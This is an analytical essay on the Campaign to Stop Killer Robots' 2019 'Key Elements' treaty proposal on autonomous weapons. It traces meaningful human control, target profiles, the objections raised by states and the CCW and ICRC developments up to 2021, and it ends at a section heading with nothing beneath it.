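# The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' 2019 Key Elements of a Treaty on Autonomous Weapons

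## From the call for a ban to a treaty outline, 2013 to 2019

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) is a short paper on what an international treaty on autonomous weapons should contain. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets based on sensor inputs, without a person choosing what it attacks. The paper proposed a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, bans on some systems, and rules for using the rest. Governments started discussing such weapons in Geneva in 2014 but have still not begun to negotiate a treaty. The review conference that ended on 21 November 2026 produced no mandate to do so.

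### The Campaign and its first demand

Seven non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York on 19 October 2012, and it launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013). They included Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (a group of scientists, ethicists and lawyers) and Article 36, a small British organisation. Several members had already worked for the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch supplied the coordinator, Mary Wareham, who still held the post in 2019. The coalition had 48 member organisations in 23 countries by late 2013 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Our first year of campaigning*, 2013) and more than 130 in 60 countries by October 2019.

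At its launch, the Campaign called for a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. It argued that these weapons would lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians on a changing battlefield, and that it would be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer should answer for an unlawful killing. It also argued that one country's deployment would push others to drop their restraint, and that governments might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers.

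All this was easy to understand, but it left unclear exactly which weapons belonged to the category. For example, some ships already carried defences that fired at incoming missiles based on sensor data, and the launch statement did not specify whether the ban would cover them.

### The law and the forum

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, recur in this debate. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Additional Protocol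 I to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, sets out all three rules.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a framework treaty with general provisions, plus separate protocols that restrict particular weapons. The five protocols so far cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another, and the parties meet every five years to review how the convention is working.

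Campaigners most often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent, because it shows that states can ban a weapon before anyone has used it in war. The parallel is limited, since the protocol bans a particular kind of device, a laser designed to blind people permanently, while autonomy is a way of functioning that many different weapons can share.

The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so in practice one objection can stop a proposal. In November 2013, 117 states agreed to hold a first four-day meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS, the name used in Geneva), though any one of them could have blocked it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots recalled applause and a collective sigh of relief when the chair's gavel came down. Informal expert meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The review conference of December 2016 then set up a Group of Governmental Experts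 (GGE), open to all parties, which began work in 2017. The mood had worsened by the end of 2018. In the Campaign's *Report on Activities 2018* (2021), Wareham complained that a single state or a small group could abuse consensus to thwart the majority.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and used it early on to criticize British policy. In March 2013, a UK minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and judged that this would be entirely legal if the controlling system appropriately assessed the principles of international humanitarian law. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two positions. It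 pointed out that a human being always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out very little.

The organisation therefore asked for meaningful control over each attack and named three minimum conditions. The operator must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was selected, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

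Three years later, Article 36 (2016) made the argument most fully in a background paper for the CCW's third expert meeting. The paper starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who merely presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. It concludes that some human control is necessary and has to pass a threshold, which it calls "meaningful". Article 36 answered the complaint that this word is vague by saying that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states had worked out what control consists of. It proposed that control consists of predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings; timely human judgement with a chance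 to intervene; and a framework of accountability.

The same paper makes a legal argument that applies however capable the machines become. Under IHL, people must make legal judgements about each "attack", which has some limits in space and time. If a weapon can roam widely for days and strike many things, its users may start to describe the whole deployment as one attack and make one judgement instead of the dozens the law was meant to require. Civilians would then be less well protected, even though no written rule had changed. This seems the strongest reason to think existing law may not be enough, because a state could claim to follow every rule while making the rules ineffective.

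The term "meaningful human control" spread quickly. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with the term and points to the briefing papers the group wrote for delegates to the CCW meetings of November 2013 and May 2014. By April 2016, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* described "emerging agreement" among states that the issue should be a central point of discussion.

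That agreement was limited. A government could endorse human control without giving up any weapon it owned or planned, and not every government would endorse it. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that most states still spoke of "human control" in 2019, but Australia and the United States objected that "control" could mean different, even contradictory, things. The United States preferred "human judgement", the term in its own military directive. At its insistence, the GGE dropped "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report, although earlier reports had used it.

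### Target profiles

Article 36's *Target profiles* (August 2019), by Richard Moyes, approaches the problem through the technology and starts by comparing two ways to use force. With a gun, an artillery shell or an ordinary aircraft bomb, a commander decides that force should land at a certain place and time because the target is there. Moyes calls this applying force to a "where and when". Other weapons apply force to a "what". The commander releases or switches on the system, sensors collect data, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon strikes if they match a stored pattern. The commander does not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike, or whether it will.

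The stored pattern is the target profile. For many landmines it is a weight, for some anti-armour munitions a heat shape, for certain torpedoes a sound, and for certain missile defences a radar signature. A profile only approximates the intended targets. Moyes's simplest example is an anti-personnel mine that explodes under anything heavier than 10 kilograms. It is meant for enemy soldiers, but a farmer, a cow or a car will also set it off. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, because fewer things weigh that much. A commander who uses a weapon that homes in on engine heat against armoured vehicles, on a road that civilians also use, cannot assess the likely harm without knowing that civilian engines match the profile too.

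A treaty could require users to understand what falls inside a target profile, including things they do not mean to hit. It could require them to limit where and for how long the weapon operates, so that their legal judgement still fits the facts when it fires. It could also ban profiles that the system changes during use, since nobody could have assessed those beforehand. Machine learning makes the first requirement harder to meet, because people may be unable to tell which features of an object trigger recognition or to foresee false alarms.

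The paper's most far-reaching suggestion was to prohibit profiles that represent people in any form. A weapon using such a profile kills someone for producing a certain pattern of sensor data, which Moyes argues dehumanises soldiers as well as civilians. Limiting the profile to enemy combatants would not remove this moral objection, and it would add a practical problem. People gain and lose combatant status, and a soldier who has surrendered or is wounded may produce much the same sensor data as one who is still fighting. Moyes concedes that existing law might permit a weapon that targets people in an area from which civilians had been effectively excluded. The proposed ban therefore rests more on morality and caution about the future than on current IHL, and a state that does not share the moral view has less reason to accept it.

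The Campaign's November paper cites *Target profiles* twice, for its scope and for its proposal on weapons that target people. A treaty covering everything that applies force to a "what" would include naval mines and missile defences that navies have relied on for years, and few governments would agree to outlaw those. A treaty with such a broad scope therefore needs rules for permitted weapons as well as bans.

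### From "ban" to "treaty elements"

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' public statements in 2019 show the change taking place. In March, it gave the GGE nine reasons for a ban treaty, including that an absolute ban would be easier to enforce than "a complex series of rules and regulations". It rejected political declarations, guidelines and codes of conduct as substitutes for new law. It said it was "time to look elsewhere" if the CCW could not produce a negotiating mandate that year, and recalled that states had negotiated some earlier weapons treaties outside the United Nations.

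By October the request had changed. Speaking to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) called for a treaty covering all systems that select and engage targets based on sensor inputs. The treaty would prohibit systems that do not allow meaningful human control and set positive obligations, or duties to act, for the others. In March, the Campaign had objected to more or less the same set of rules and regulations in its rivals' proposals.

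None of the statements explains the shift outright. *Target profiles*, published in between, probably accounts for part of it. The rest seems to come from the GGE's decisions that August. The group agreed on a list of principles and on a plan to spend two more years on a "normative and operational framework" for LAWS, but nobody had said what such a framework would contain. In October the Campaign dismissed talk of vague normative frameworks as "diplomatic treading water" and said the framework the world needed was a legal instrument, so it then had to show what that instrument would look like.

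At the annual CCW meeting of 13 to 15 November 2019, the 91 attending states confirmed the August plan and endorsed eleven Guiding Principles. Under these, IHL applies fully to LAWS, and humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines. States should check the legality of new weapons, assess risks during design and testing, and guard against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. Policy should neither treat the machines as if they were human nor hamper civilian technology. Under the last principle, the CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue, which suited states that wanted to keep the talks there.

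Ten of the eleven principles dated from 2018. The only new one was the third, under which "human–machine interaction" should ensure compliance with the law, with its quality and extent depending on context (Article 36, 2019). The principles prohibit no weapon and do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control". The meeting gave the GGE ten days in 2020 and ten to twenty in 2021 to agree on recommendations about "aspects of the normative and operational framework", in time for the review conference at the end of 2021. Article 36 found the quoted wording baffling (*Struggling for meaning at the CCW*, 2019).

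Support for a ban was wide but came mostly from states without such weapons. Wareham and Kantack's *Report on Activities* (2020) listed thirty states that wanted a ban, up from 28 a year earlier, after the addition of Jordan and Namibia. About a dozen states opposed any new international law on autonomous weapons. They included the United States, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom, four of the five countries with high-tech militaries that the Campaign had named in 2013 as moving towards full combat autonomy. The fifth, China, counted as a supporter of a ban, but it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons and not their development or production. Because the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW) worked by consensus, the thirty supporters could not outvote the opponents. On 14 November, Wareham urged states to open negotiations "here at the CCW or elsewhere" in the Campaign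 to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons annual meeting* (2019).

The Campaign had introduced *Key Elements* at a side event the day before. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, prepared the paper with her law students. According to the International Human Rights Clinic (2020), the team worked on the proposal for about a year, analysing government positions, legal precedents and technical publications, and consulting lawyers, ethicists and technology experts. The clinic credits six students with research, analysis and writing for the paper and a companion Q&A: Alev Erhan, Ayako Fujihara, Matthew Griechen, Richard Millett, Daniel Moubayed and Shaiba Rather. Docherty had also written *Losing Humanity*, the November 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch and the clinic argued for a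 ban.

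## What the 2019 paper proposes, and the objections to it

*Key Elements* runs to nine short pages and contains no treaty language. The Campaign left the wording to negotiators.

### Scope and control

Key Elements kept the broad scope that the Campaign had asked for in October, covering every weapon that uses sensors to select targets, including those already in service. Its restrictions would apply to a narrower group. The Campaign explained in a February 2020 question-and-answer paper that states would have to assess every such system, so that a troublesome one could not escape review. If the treaty covered only "fully autonomous weapons", the Campaign's name for systems that attack without meaningful human control, a government could avoid scrutiny by denying that its weapon was one.

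The Campaign traced most of its objections to these weapons, from the loss of human dignity to the difficulty of holding anyone liable, to the absence of such control. Drawing on states' statements and expert publications, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots broke control down into three groups of components:

- Decision-making components concern the operator, who should understand the operational environment, understand how the system functions and what it might identify as a target, and have enough time to deliberate.
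- Technological components are features of the weapon. It should be predictable (it behaves as people expect) and reliable (it does so consistently), it should relay relevant information to the operator, and a person should be able to intervene after activation.
- Operational components limit how people use the weapon. They cover the time between a person's legal assessment and the strike, how long the system operates, the nature and size of the area, and the types of target, such as equipment or personnel.

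The Campaign says that no single component amounts to meaningful human control. An abort button, for example, lets an operator stop a weapon, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2019) warned that this kind of supervision is no panacea, because operators trust machines too readily, lose track of the situation and feel less responsible for the result.

The Campaign left it to negotiators and further study of the technology to settle how much of each component is enough and which components a treaty should make compulsory. Docherty (2020), in *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty*, went slightly further and wanted the treaty to include such components as prerequisites, but she gave no figures either. Later publications still use similar components. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) groups them into limits on the weapon, on its surroundings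 and on human–machine interaction during use. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, still described users' understanding of a system as a key component.

### The core obligations

The proposal's broadest provision is a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The Campaign applied it to conduct rather than to a type of weapon because nobody can predict which technologies will cause problems. The general obligation would also close loopholes in the treaty's specific rules and guide their interpretation. Because police also use force, it would cover law enforcement as well as armed conflict. The Campaign acknowledged that human rights law treats force somewhat differently from international humanitarian law, and that the treaty might have to allow for this.

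Alongside this general duty, the Campaign proposed two prohibitions on developing, producing and using certain weapons. It did not mention stockpiling or transfer, both of which the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids, or explain why it left them out. The Campaign was more confident about one prohibition than the other.

Key Elements proposes that the treaty ban systems that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The Campaign's example was a system that becomes too complex for its users to understand, perhaps because it relies on machine learning or because critical settings can change without a person's authorisation. This ban follows directly from the general obligation to maintain control, since no state can do so with a weapon that nobody can control. It is less clear how many weapons the ban would cover. The February 2020 paper gives systems that "apply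 force based on machine learning" as an example of excessive complexity. Read broadly, that would include any munition with a trained image recogniser. The November 2019 wording points to a narrower test, whether the effects are unpredictable and inexplicable, and would leave some of those munitions outside the ban.

The treaty *could* also ban systems that select and engage human beings, even under meaningful human control. Weapons under such control satisfy the general obligation, so this ban needs a separate justification. The Campaign based the ban on human dignity, following Article 36's argument against target profiles that represent people. It added that these weapons might, intentionally or not, single out people by age, gender or other social markers. A government could reject the dignity argument and omit this ban while accepting the rest of the paper.

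The Campaign does not seem to have decided how firmly to hold this position. Its February 2020 paper drops the "could" and lists the ban as part of the proposed treaty, but four months later the paper's author, Docherty, again wrote that the prohibitions "could extend" to such systems.

Positive obligations drawn from the list of components would apply to all other weapons within the treaty's scope. States could require operators to understand a system before activating it, set minimum standards of predictability and reliability, or confine systems to certain periods and areas. The Campaign offered these as options to combine or choose between. The obligations are meant to make it unlawful to use an otherwise acceptable weapon as a fully autonomous one.

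The remaining elements are standard for a weapons treaty: a preamble, reporting by states, verification or cooperative compliance measures, regular meetings, national implementing measures and a threshold for entry into force. The February paper adds that national laws should include criminal penalties. The November paper has one sentence on verification, which may be the hardest of these elements to achieve. An autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remotely operated one, because the difference may lie entirely in the software.

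### Three weapons under the scheme

The Campaign itself considered the example of Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, which fire on incoming rockets and missiles when their sensors detect them. Both fall within the treaty's proposed scope. But they operate within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, attack munitions and not people, and allow a human override, so the Campaign thought the final treaty would be unlikely to restrict them. They do lack one of the listed components, because nobody has time to deliberate over each incoming missile. A commander deliberates earlier, when deciding whether to switch the system on, and the narrow range of targets makes up for the missing time. Evidently one component can compensate for another, though the Campaign never explained to what extent.

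A hypothetical munition circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches one model of enemy air-defence radar. Its user checks a stretch of desert for civilians, launches the munition an hour later, lets it search an area of 10 by 10 kilometres for 30 minutes, and can call off the attack by radio. The user's information is at most 90 minutes old when the munition strikes. This use would probably satisfy the treaty.

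Suppose instead that the same munition searches 100 by 100 kilometres for 12 hours, over towns and an airport, with no radio link. It covers 100 times the area for 24 times as long, the user's information may be 13 hours old, and the enemy may have moved the radar next to a hospital. The positive obligations would presumably forbid this use. But neither prohibition would apply, because people can control the munition if they choose to and its target profile describes a radar, not a person, so a state could join the treaty and keep the weapon. The paper also doesn't settle the cases in between that a military lawyer would ask about, such as a search of 900 square kilometres for three hours.

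The other invented weapon is a small drone that attacks anything with the heat and shape of a standing adult. Its operator sends it into a walled compound, 200 by 200 metres, for ten minutes, watches the video and can stop it at any moment. This is tighter control than the munition's user had even in the desert, and it may well meet the general obligation. The drone would still be illegal under a treaty that banned targeting people, but the Campaign says only that a treaty "could" include that ban. Without it, the drone would be legal, subject to the positive obligations.

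If the ban rests on dignity, it is slightly odd that it would cover the drone but not the munition, which may also kill people, namely the radar's crew. This is because the ban depends on what the sensor data represent, not on who dies. A defender of the ban could answer that the munition's user attacks a military object and accepts that people may die, as in ordinary bombing, whereas the drone's user makes people themselves the pattern to be matched. Whether that difference is large enough to justify an absolute ban is a moral question, and the paper's two sentences on dignity do little to answer it.

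### Whether existing law is enough

The United States and Russia both held that IHL already covers autonomous weapons. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) makes the more detailed case and describes three ways to use autonomy. In the first, a missile homes in on a target that its operator has already chosen, and the law applies almost exactly as it does to an unguided weapon. In the second, a computer assesses a possible target for a person who then decides, and how far that person may rely on it depends on its rate of false alarms, the other evidence and the urgency. In the third, a weapon strikes targets that its user did not know about when activating it, as missile defences and anti-tank mines do.

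Only the use against unknown targets resembles what the Campaign feared. The *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists what a commander should weigh in that case, including which civilians are likely to be in the area while the weapon operates, how reliably it identifies military objectives, and how well precautions such as warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms work. American officials also expected autonomy to spare civilians. They suggested that a system that attacks only enemy forces entering an area might do less harm than a minefield or artillery fire, and that choosing it could itself count as a precaution under IHL.

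In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia said it saw no convincing reason to restrict autonomous weapons or adapt IHL to them, and that each state should choose its own forms of control. It also proposed a definition that excludes ordnance, and so probably excludes the anti-radar munition above. But its list of ways to exercise control includes limits on target types, duration and area, as well as timely intervention, all of which also appear in the Campaign's paper.

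The Campaign replied that people wrote IHL for people, at a time when nobody could foresee full autonomy. A treaty would settle disputes over interpretation and also cover development, production and policing. Docherty added that telling a fighter from a civilian often means reading intentions from gestures and tone of voice, and that nobody could program a machine in advance for every situation where it might have to weigh proportionality. These claims about what machines cannot do are the weaker part of the reply, because machines improve. Docherty noted that better technology would still leave many of the other concerns unresolved.

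American officials denied that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, since people remain responsible for their decisions whatever weapon they use. But the 2020 commentaries also state that unintended harm from accidents or malfunctions is not in itself a violation of IHL. So if a weapon does something nobody could have foreseen, it is possible that nobody has broken the law. The same is true of an ordinary bomb with a faulty fin, but the gap would widen as armies adopted less predictable weapons.

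Human control does not guarantee lawful conduct either. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes how operators of Russian drones in Ukraine, steering them in real time through fibre-optic cables, have deliberately attacked civilians. The proposed treaty would do little about such attacks, which IHL already forbids.

The remaining disagreement seems narrower than the slogans suggest. Both sides would have commanders consider time, area, reliability and type of target, but the Campaign wanted binding minimums, while the two governments wanted each state to judge for itself. Article 36 worried that a state could treat one long, roaming deployment as a single "attack", which is a good reason to prefer minimums. In the separate dispute over the ban on targeting people, Docherty appealed to the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision that protects people under the principles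 of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule exists. Russia answered that those principles cannot be a sufficient ground for banning a weapon.

### Control, judgement and vagueness

Another objection was that "meaningful human control" is too vague for a treaty. The Campaign pointed out that law often relies on such standards. Criminal courts ask whether a commander had "effective command and control" over subordinates who committed crimes, and the International Court of Justice asks whether a state had "effective control" over an armed group. Court decisions, commentaries and state practice made those terms clearer over time. But judges apply these tests after the event, whereas a weapon's designer needs to know beforehand what the treaty allows. The Campaign also did not propose a court. Precise positive obligations could solve the problem, but only if states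 agreed on the numerical limits.

The United States preferred the term "judgement" to "control". Its military directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) argues that the two are different. An operator may control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement, by reflexively pressing a button whenever the machine recommends a strike. Taking control away from a person can also serve that person's intentions. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. On this view, control is a useful means of complying with the law but should not be an end in itself, and how much human involvement is appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation.

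The Campaign answered that judgement is only a mental process, while a person with control can also act to make sure that the machine follows that judgement. The Campaign considered "intervention", another proposed alternative to "control", even weaker than "judgement", because someone who can interfere with events does not necessarily direct them.

The American button example is a good objection to requiring only "control", but it does not really apply to the Campaign's proposal, which also requires understanding and time for deliberation. Article 36 had used nearly the same example in 2016 to explain why control must be meaningful. The American position differs in asking for "appropriate" judgement, which lets each government decide how much is enough. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) tests that flexibility against accounts of Israel's Lavender system in Gaza,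 which generated tens of thousands of potential human targets. Operators often spent only about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. Israel's rules differ from American ones, but the case suggests that a flexible standard can quickly become a formality under pressure.

Formal human approval of every target is also awkward for the Campaign, because a government could argue that a human, not sensor processing, has determined what to attack, and that the system therefore falls outside the treaty.

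### Civilian research and the strength of the ban

Russia objected that civilian and military work on autonomy are hard to separate because both use the same technologies. A Russian paper quoted in Defense One (2017) called this difficulty "an essential obstacle". The Campaign replied that the treaty would ban research and development only if the technology had no use except in fully autonomous weapons or was explicitly intended for them. The treaty would also ban building such weapons from dual-use technology.

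This should reassure civilian laboratories, but it makes the ban on development rather weak. Hardly any software is useful only for fully autonomous weapons, so most cases would depend on what the developer intended, and a company can always describe its targeting software as an aid to human operators. The treaty would have to rely mainly on its bans on production and use.

Some supporters of a ban worried that rules for permitted weapons, known as positive obligations, would weaken the prohibition. The Campaign had rejected such rules in March 2019, but by February 2020 it held that they create no exceptions to the ban and apply only to weapons the ban does not cover. This reads the proposal correctly, but the ban leaves out many weapons, as the anti-radar munition shows. Few weapons are uncontrollable by nature, because people can use most of them under at least some control. In practice,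 then, "prohibit fully autonomous weapons" means outlawing a small set of systems and regulating a much larger one. If states negotiated weak positive obligations, the supporters' worry would be justified.

### Rosert and Sauer, and the choice of forum

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists who favoured binding regulation, criticised the Campaign's strategy in 2020. They compared it with the successful efforts against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. Those weapons were easy to recognise and caused characteristic injuries, blindness and lost limbs, whereas an autonomous weapon may look like any other weapon and leaves no distinctive wound. They also thought it unwise to rely on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better technology might make that claim obsolete.

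They recommended that the Campaign put human dignity at the centre of its case, replace its call for a ban with a call for a positive obligation to keep human control, and challenge the CCW's habit of deciding by consensus. The 2019 paper had already endorsed a positive obligation, as they acknowledged, and it lists dignity first among its reasons for requiring human control. But it kept the prohibitions, and it used legal arguments alongside the moral one.

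There was no such overlap on where to negotiate the treaty. Rosert and Sauer argued that the convention does not strictly require consensus, so supporters could press for a majority vote within it. They thought it was too early to leave the convention because few states supported a ban and no government was leading the effort the way Canada had on landmines and Norway had on cluster munitions. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) attributes the slow progress in Geneva partly to armed forces' reluctance to give up the military value of autonomy.

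By February 2020, the Campaign had concluded that a strong treaty would probably have to be negotiated outside the CCW. It suggested using the UN General Assembly, where states had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty and the nuclear weapons ban, or an independent process like those that produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties. It argued that states could "move faster and aim higher" without the CCW's consensus rule.

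The obvious drawback is that the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons might stay away, as China, India and Russia did from the landmine negotiations. Docherty answered that past treaties had created a stigma that influenced even states and armed groups outside them. If Rosert and Sauer are right that autonomous weapons are hard to recognise, a similar stigma may be difficult to create for them.

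## How states took up the elements, 2020 to 2023

In 2020 the GGE's chair, the Latvian ambassador Janis Karklins, asked governments how they would apply the eleven Guiding Principles and what a "normative and operational framework" should contain. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also responded, in May, with its *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020), which condensed *Key Elements* to five pages and kept the three kinds of obligation and the components of control. The Campaign urged governments to use their own papers to name the factors that make human control sufficient and to describe the legal framework they wanted. It now saw some value in political declarations and codes of conduct, though not as a substitute for a treaty.

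### Borrowing from older treaties

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), by Docherty and four of the students who had worked on *Key Elements*, looks for a model for each element in existing law. It responds to some governments' suggestion that the technology's novelty would make a treaty hard to draft. The paper grants that no single treaty could serve as a template.

They pointed to Additional Protocol I as a model for the general obligation. Its Article 48 states the principle of distinction in one sentence, and later articles turn it into specific bans and duties, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the duty to take precautions. The proposed treaty would work the same way, with meaningful human control in place of distinction.

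For the ban on uncontrollable weapons, they used the Mine Ban Treaty as a precedent. It outlaws anti-personnel mines that explode when someone comes near, but not those that a soldier watches and sets off by remote control, so the distinction is whether a person decides to set off the mine. The precedent is an imperfect fit because the treaty also leaves out anti-vehicle mines, which can explode without anyone deciding when. It is a better model for a ban on weapons that target people, which is how the Red Cross used it a year later.

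The protocol banning blinding lasers was used to answer the worry that a treaty would hinder civilian research. Twenty-five years after states adopted the ban, surgeons still operate on eyes with lasers and armed forces still use lasers against equipment. But the comparison is imperfect because autonomy, unlike a blinding laser, is not a distinct device.

### The drafters compare notes

The GGE met from 21 to 25 September 2020, partly in Geneva and partly online because of the pandemic. Only 56 of the CCW's 125 parties took part. Russia stayed away and later insisted that the meeting had "no official status".

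Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic used recordings of the session, their own notes and the chair's summary to compare governments' statements with the Campaign's elements. They published the results as Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (July 2021). Of the 46 states that spoke, at least 30 used the term "human control", and at least 16 of those referred to "meaningful human control" as a term that they or others embraced. At least 13 states objected to the use of autonomous weapons against people, and at least 12 wanted operators to understand how a system works. Eight named states, including France and Germany, supported limits on time and area.

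These figures show that the Campaign's vocabulary was common in the discussions, but they are weaker evidence of support for its treaty. India was one of the 16, and a year later Human Rights Watch (2021) listed it with Russia and the United States as the most notable opponents of new law. The figure of 13 is also less reliable than it looks, because elsewhere the study lists the same 13 states as having serious concerns about delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. That concern is broader, and a government could share it and still accept a closely supervised weapon that targets people.

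The organisations that made the comparison had also drafted the proposal, so they had some reason to read ambiguous statements generously. For example, they counted support for human control as implicit support for banning weapons that lack it. Even a neutral count could not have shown that states were following the Campaign. According to Human Rights Watch, the drafters had drawn the components of control from the positions of states and experts, so some of the agreement predated the proposal.

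### The Red Cross position

The other obvious source for states was the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has long helped to prepare new rules of IHL. It had called for limits on autonomous weapons since 2015 but had left open whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 the ICRC (2021) settled the question in favour of law and made three recommendations:

- States should prohibit unpredictable systems, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
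- They should prohibit systems designed or used to apply force against persons.
- They should regulate all others by limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, and by requiring effective human supervision.

The ICRC's recommendations clearly resemble *Key Elements*, but the ICRC did not cite it. Its background paper cites Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* and a 2019 note by Article 36 on targeting people, and otherwise draws mostly on the ICRC's own earlier work, including a 2020 study with the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The recommendations contain no general obligation and do not use the phrase "meaningful human control".

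The ICRC also argued more fully for the second prohibition than the Campaign had in its two sentences on dignity. Like Moyes, it doubted that a target profile could account for changes in people's legal status. A warship or a military radar, by contrast, remains a military objective whatever its crew is doing. The ICRC found it hard to picture a realistic battle in which a weapon that targeted people would not run a significant risk of breaking the law. A government can accept this argument without sharing any particular view of dignity.

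It added that the ban would match present practice, since it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from landmines. A UN panel's March 2021 report on the fighting in Libya, quoted in Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, had already cast some doubt on this. The panel wrote that drones such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had "hunted down" convoys and retreating soldiers, and that the systems could attack without a data link to an operator. The quoted passage does not establish that any of them had selected a person on its own.

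The ICRC went further than the Campaign's options for the regulated weapons. It suggested limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature and their use to places where there are no civilians. Under these limits, the hypothetical anti-radar munition from the last section would be allowed over the empty desert but not over the towns, and nobody would need to decide how large an area is too large.

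### The state papers of 2021

The next round of talks remained informal because Russia would accept only fully in-person meetings, as Acheson (2021) explains in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 1*. Delegates met online from 28 June to 2 July 2021 to discuss written proposals. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the informal discussions on autonomous weapon systems* (2021), 105 parties had by then contributed recommendations, alone or in groups.

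Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay submitted the paper closest to the Campaign's scheme. The Campaign commended it for identifying the key elements of a response and for recommending a ban on systems that target people. After growing to ten members, the group called for a CCW protocol banning fully autonomous weapons, anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and systems without enough predictability, reliability, oversight or explainability. Its joint statement in August also asked for positive obligations and for meaningful human control over the use of force, which meant the group had taken up all three parts of the 2019 structure. SIPRI counted 13 members by the end of the year.

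Brazil, Chile and Mexico made a separate proposal in 2021. They wanted to ban, among others, systems that make life-and-death decisions, lack human control, or are too complex for people to understand. Chile and Mexico's more detailed *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022), based on that proposal, would prohibit weapons that humans cannot control, that cannot comply with IHL, or whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons would be subject to "positive obligations", including limits on the time and area of operation, constant supervision, and a safeguard against systems changing their mission without human approval.

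"Positive obligations" and "meaningful human control" are the Campaign's terms, although others used them too. The test of whether effects can be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" comes almost word for word from the ICRC. The two governments cite neither organisation for their draft, but credit a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, with raising the questions they are trying to answer. Chile had already proposed its own ban on weapons "that cannot be controlled by humans" at the September 2020 meeting.

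The Group of 10's list also combines terms from different sources. "Fully autonomous weapons" is the Campaign's term, and the ICRC used "anti-personnel" to describe weapons that target people. The ICRC had published its position only weeks before the June papers, so the wording is not enough to establish who persuaded whom.

The Campaign had the opportunity to influence these papers. That spring it circulated its *Recommendations on the Normative and Operational Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems* to diplomats, and its submissions went to the GGE alongside those of governments. In August, its *Momentum towards a new legal framework* said that the Campaign's campaigners and experts had motivated the convergence, but an advocacy group could be expected to say this whether or not it was true. The Campaign probably influenced the Group of 10, though this is not documented. Elsewhere, the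 record seems to show only a shared stock of ideas.

### Two tiers instead of three obligations

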